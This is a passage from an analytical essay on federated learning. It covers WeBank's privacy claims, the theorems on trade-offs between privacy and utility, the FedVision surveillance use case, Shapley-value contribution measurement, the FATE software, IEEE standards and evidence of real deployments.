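By December 2022, Yang had narrowed his privacy claim considerably. In *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Yang (2022) says that no information leaks to a "semi-honest" server, provided the encryption is secure. A semi-honest server follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the numbers it receives. The claim doesn't cover the other parties or the finished model. Another slide shows differential privacy as a component of federated learning, which corrects the account in the CACM article.

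His research had already gone further. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, with Yang as corresponding author, prove that a party cannot in general have perfect privacy and full accuracy at once. They measure privacy loss by how far an attacker's beliefs about the data shift after seeing what a party sends. Utility loss is the drop in the model's performance compared with training without protection. In simplified form, the theorem is:

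a × (privacy loss) + b × (utility loss) > c

The numbers a, b and c depend on the data, the attack and the type of protection, and c is above zero. With invented values of a = b = 1 and c = 0.2, a system that limits privacy loss to 0.05 must lose more than 0.15 in utility. The theorem covers horizontal systems, so it doesn't directly apply to the loan model. It also doesn't give the size of c for a particular company, and if c were small, the trade-off would be unimportant in practice.

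*Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) adds speed to the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Its theorem is that in certain scenarios no method can bring privacy loss, utility loss and efficiency loss close to zero at the same time. The theorem assumes that most altered versions of the model perform worse than the best one. Otherwise, adding noise would not make the model less accurate, because almost any set of parameters would work about as well.

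Encryption greatly slowed the training of WeBank's loan model. Chen told DigFin that a training run of 10 hours without encryption would take at least 100 hours with it, and perhaps 1,000. The bank could accept this because it updated the model only about every six months, but he said that limited computing power would rule out many uses with larger data or more frequent updates. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. Yang's slides describe BatchCrypt, a method that rounds gradients to short whole numbers and encrypts many of them together. In tests, it made encrypted training 23 to 93 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

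## The offer to companies and public authorities, and what came of it

A federated system needs companies that want to train a model together, and usually someone to coordinate them. WeBank offered companies a way to get better models without giving up their data. The CACM article offered public authorities the job of coordinator.

### The offer to companies

Yang told DigFin that data is like money and that sharing it is "like a joint investment". According to the DigFin article, smaller institutions could test their models on data that only the largest firms could otherwise access, including records of individuals and small businesses.

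The Chinese texts also promised all participants equal standing. Zhang and colleagues list this as a feature of federated learning and cite V2.0 for the prediction that "win-win" cooperation will lower the cost of using the technology and create new kinds of business built on joint models.

The parties are equal in that none has to hand over its records, but their roles can differ a lot. In a vertical project, the party with the label, such as the bank in the loan model, usually starts the project and does most of the scheduling. The other party only supplies data and computation.

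WeBank also had a development roadmap, which called for local and global standards, use cases and an industry data alliance. It was aimed at a fairly small number of companies with large datasets. In October 2021 Tao Fan, who led federated learning development at WeBank, made a similar pitch for using the technology inside a single company. His slides show payment, life insurance and property insurance departments that want each other's data but won't expose their own.

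Competition hindered the alliance idea. In its March 2022 white paper on federated learning in finance, to which WeBank contributed, the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance reported that many large institutions did not want to train models with their rivals, while many small and medium-sized ones were eager to. Vertical projects were more common in Chinese finance, for example between a bank and a phone operator, which don't compete for the same business.

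### A government department as coordinator

Cheng and colleagues mention the public role in one sentence, where they write that the coordinator can be "an authority such as a government department" or be replaced by a secure computing node. They add that the parties can also work without a coordinator. But according to the notes on V2.0 in *Learn FedML*, federated learning needs a third party to combine and manage the models, unlike blockchain, which works without a central body.

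According to the Beijing alliance, companies struggle to find an independent third party that they all trust, and working without one can require more computation and extra equipment. For finance and government projects, the alliance therefore suggests a coordinator with a supervisory role that all sides accept. It also proposes that a regulator could audit a disputed training run if the parties cannot do so without exposing more data.

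Neither text discusses the risks of making the state the coordinator. In the encrypted procedure the coordinator holds the decryption key, and a company can replace a commercial coordinator that misuses its key more easily than it can replace its regulator.

In one of the alliance's cases, public bodies supplied data instead. China Merchants Bank trained models with several government departments to find promising business customers. It also used a government web portal to attract loan applicants, who could authorise the use of their data with a click.

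### FedVision

The CACM article's second use case is FedVision, the object detector that several surveillance companies train together. Cheng and colleagues cite privacy and the high cost of transmitting video as reasons for not collecting the footage in one place. The training loop is nearly the same as in Google's method, with surveillance companies in place of phones. In each round, a company makes a few passes through the footage in its own "edge cloud", which is storage and computing power close to the cameras. It then encrypts its model's parameters and sends them to the server. The rounds continue until the training meets a set stopping condition.

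Every company receives the complete model and can run it alone, unlike the partners in the loan model. The article suggests fire detection as a use, which makes sense because a single company has probably filmed few fires. The article doesn't report how many companies took part or how well the model worked.

"Privacy-preserving" here means that the footage stays with the company that recorded it, so there are fewer copies that could leak and the other companies don't receive it. This changes much less for someone who walks past a camera, because the company still records her, stores the video and can use it for training, and she has no say in what the model is for. Staff may also have to look through the footage and mark the fires before training.

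The article's five-point definition covers only what the parties can learn about each other's data. The same companies could use the same procedure to train a model that picks out people in a crowd, and the training would still satisfy the definition. Few people would object to a fire detector, but that is because of its purpose, not how the companies trained it.

### Why a party with good data would join

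The strongest hospital in the stroke project gained almost nothing from joining. The invoice agency in the loan model doesn't lend money, so a better credit model is of little use to it unless the bank pays for its help. Progress can also be slow; according to DigFin, the loan model took up to four months to become useful.

If sharing data is a joint investment, the investors need to know the size of each stake. Cheng and colleagues leave this to "further studies" and ask only that rewards make the federation "fair and sustainable". They cite one paper on the subject, by Richardson and colleagues, about rewarding data according to its influence on the model.

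The simplest way to measure a party's contribution is to train the model with and without its data and compare the results. This can badly undervalue two parties that hold similar data. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bank's model has an AUC of 0.64 on its own, 0.70 with data from either of two phone operators, and 0.71 with data from both. Removing one operator's data lowers the AUC by only 0.01, so each operator would be paid for a gain of 0.01, although together they added 0.07.

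Game theory offers a fairer split, called the Shapley value, which averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Each operator adds 0.06 if it joins first and 0.01 if it joins second:

(0.06 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.035

The two shares now add up to the full 0.07. But an exact calculation requires a model for every combination of parties, which means 1,024 models for ten operators. At 100 hours for each encrypted run, the low end of Chen's estimate for the loan model, training them one after another would take almost 12 years. Faster approximations exist, but the companies would still have to agree on how much of the gain belongs to the bank, since there would be no model without its loan outcomes.

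Zhang and colleagues wrote in September 2021 that federated learning "includes" incentives and a market for the value of data. This described an aim more than existing products. Half a year later, the Beijing alliance reported that businesses urgently needed a way to divide the gains, but that reward schemes based on game theory were still immature and the leading suppliers had not widely adopted effective ones.

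Cheating makes this harder. Since nobody can inspect the other parties' records, a party can train on made-up data, which the alliance lists as a known attack. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of cheating. A free rider contributes random or guessed data to get the model for nothing, and a fraudulent party manipulates the measurement of contributions to inflate its reward. Wu, Qin and colleagues found no complete defence against either. Only two of the 23 vertical algorithms they compared dealt with measuring contributions fairly.

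### FATE

WeBank released FATE, its federated learning software, in February 2019. On 25 June the Linux Foundation (2019), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over hosting it. This gave companies some assurance that a competitor would not control the software alone. The first seven organisations to commit included WeBank, its founder Tencent and 4Paradigm, a company Yang had co-founded, so the initial support came partly from organisations with existing ties to WeBank.

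Support for FATE grew over the next two years. According to Tao Fan's slide presentation *FATE项目简介* (November 2021), the card network UnionPay joined the project's technical committee in June 2020. All four of China's largest state banks had joined by mid-2021, one of them through its technology subsidiary.

The figures for the wider community are harder to interpret. In September 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported more than 700 companies and 300 universities and research institutes, without giving a source. Two months later, WeBank's own figures were more than 570 companies and 350 universities. The counts probably use different definitions. Both seem to cover organisations whose developers had joined the FATE community, so neither measures how many had a working system. On GitHub, where developers share code, FATE had about 3,100 stars at the end of May 2021, second among federated learning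 projects to PySyft, which had 7,300.

Fan's slides also cite a survey by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which found that 55% of Chinese privacy-computing products used or drew on open-source projects. Fan describes FATE as the main one, but the 55% covers all such projects.

Other companies had also launched platforms, but most of these platforms could not work together. A bank with several partners might have to install a different system for each. The technology was meant to connect isolated data, but the Beijing alliance said the result was "computing islands". In June 2021 the FATE committee set up a working group on the problem, led by UnionPay.

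### Standards and the appeal to lawmakers

The standards part of WeBank's roadmap produced the clearest results. Yang chaired the working group that wrote IEEE 3652.1-2020, a guide to federated learning from the engineering association IEEE (2020). The guide defines the method, explains when to use each form, and covers performance and legal requirements. IEEE guides only describe options, so companies don't have to follow them.

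A white paper followed on 15 June 2021. IEEE (2021) addressed it to lawmakers, policy makers and manufacturers, among others, and offered it as a possible basis for laws, certifications and product ratings. Its summary repeats the strong version of WeBank's legal argument, that many routine operations, including merging user data from several sources to train a model, are "considered to be illegal". It also states that federated learning does not allow any party to infer another's private information. Lawmakers who relied on this summary would have overestimated both the legal problem and the protection that federated learning offers.

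IEEE was already working on a more cautious document. It had authorised a separate project on privacy and security in federated learning on 25 March 2021, almost three months before the white paper appeared. The resulting recommended practice, which IEEE (2024) published under a different chair, covers malicious and accidental failures, defences and ways to assess the risks.

It is difficult to say how much of this growth WeBank caused. PySyft dates from 2017, before V1.0. CAICT issued product requirements for federated learning in 2020, too early for the IEEE white paper to have prompted them. Chinese data policy and the new laws of 2021 were also pushing companies towards federated learning. CAICT's 2022 report on uses of the technology, *联邦学习场景应用研究报告*, describes the industry's growth alongside those laws and does not list WeBank as a contributor. WeBank's influence is easiest to trace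 where others used its code. The start-up Clustar, for example, built a commercial system on FATE.

### Cross-company use up to 2025

In 2022 the Beijing alliance described Chinese financial institutions' use of federated learning as small-scale pilots, mainly in marketing and risk control. It considered the results good. Three of its cases come with figures:

| Partners | Purpose | Reported result |
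|---|---|---|
| The bank ICBC and its fund-management subsidiary | Predict bond defaults | AUC above 0.8 |
| A bank and a phone operator | Detect money laundering | Recall (the share of true cases found) and accuracy both up by more than 3% |
| A bank and a consumer-services app, using FATE | Find likely credit card customers | Lift for the top 20% of customers up from 1.85 to 2.45 |

Lift compares a model with random selection. A random fifth of customers would contain about 20% of those who go on to take a card. A lift of 1.85 raises that to 37%, and 2.45 to 49%, which is a large improvement for a marketing department. But the alliance doesn't give the number of customers, and none of the three cases includes a comparison with a model trained on pooled data.

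Some of the cases are also weak evidence of cooperation between independent companies. In one, ICBC worked with its own subsidiary. In another, China Merchants Bank and the insurer Ping An checked each other's lists of suspicious customers through encrypted queries, which is useful against fraud but involves no joint training of a model.

Later that year, *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which Yang co-authored, described "rapid growth" in both research and real-world use. In February 2025, Wu and colleagues, one of whom worked at WeBank, wrote that very few vertical systems had been deployed. Both statements can be true if use grew quickly from almost nothing. Wu and colleagues took theirs from two earlier surveys and did not count deployments themselves.

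They did test how often datasets fit together in the way that vertical training requires. They used a collection of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and treated each database as a separate party. They drew 1,000 at random, compared every pair, and repeated this ten times. Among the pairs with some direct or indirect connection, they found:

| How the two databases fit together | Share of pairs | Algorithms that handle it (of 23) |
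|---|---|---|
| All records match exactly | 0.2% | 23 |
| Some records match exactly | 3.5% | 6 |
| Shared columns but no exact matches | 70.9% | 2 |
| No shared columns | 25.4% | 0 |

Nearly all the research therefore assumes the rarest case. But the percentages probably make the outlook for companies seem worse than it is. Wikidata doesn't contain customer records, and companies choose partners they expect to share customers with. A bank and a shop can often match people by phone number. In the ICBC case, more than 95% of the companies matched. WeBank's procedure also works when only some of the records match.

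The study is more convincing on products, routes and houses, which often lack a common identifier, and on cases where the law or anonymity prevents matching. For example, a bank that wants to work with a Bitcoin company to detect money laundering can't link its customers to anonymous wallets.

Wu and colleagues conclude that vertical algorithms are not yet ready for widespread use, partly because of the law. WeBank had expected strict privacy rules to push companies towards federated learning, but Wu and colleagues write that such rules often hold it back, because a single unresolved privacy risk can stop a project.
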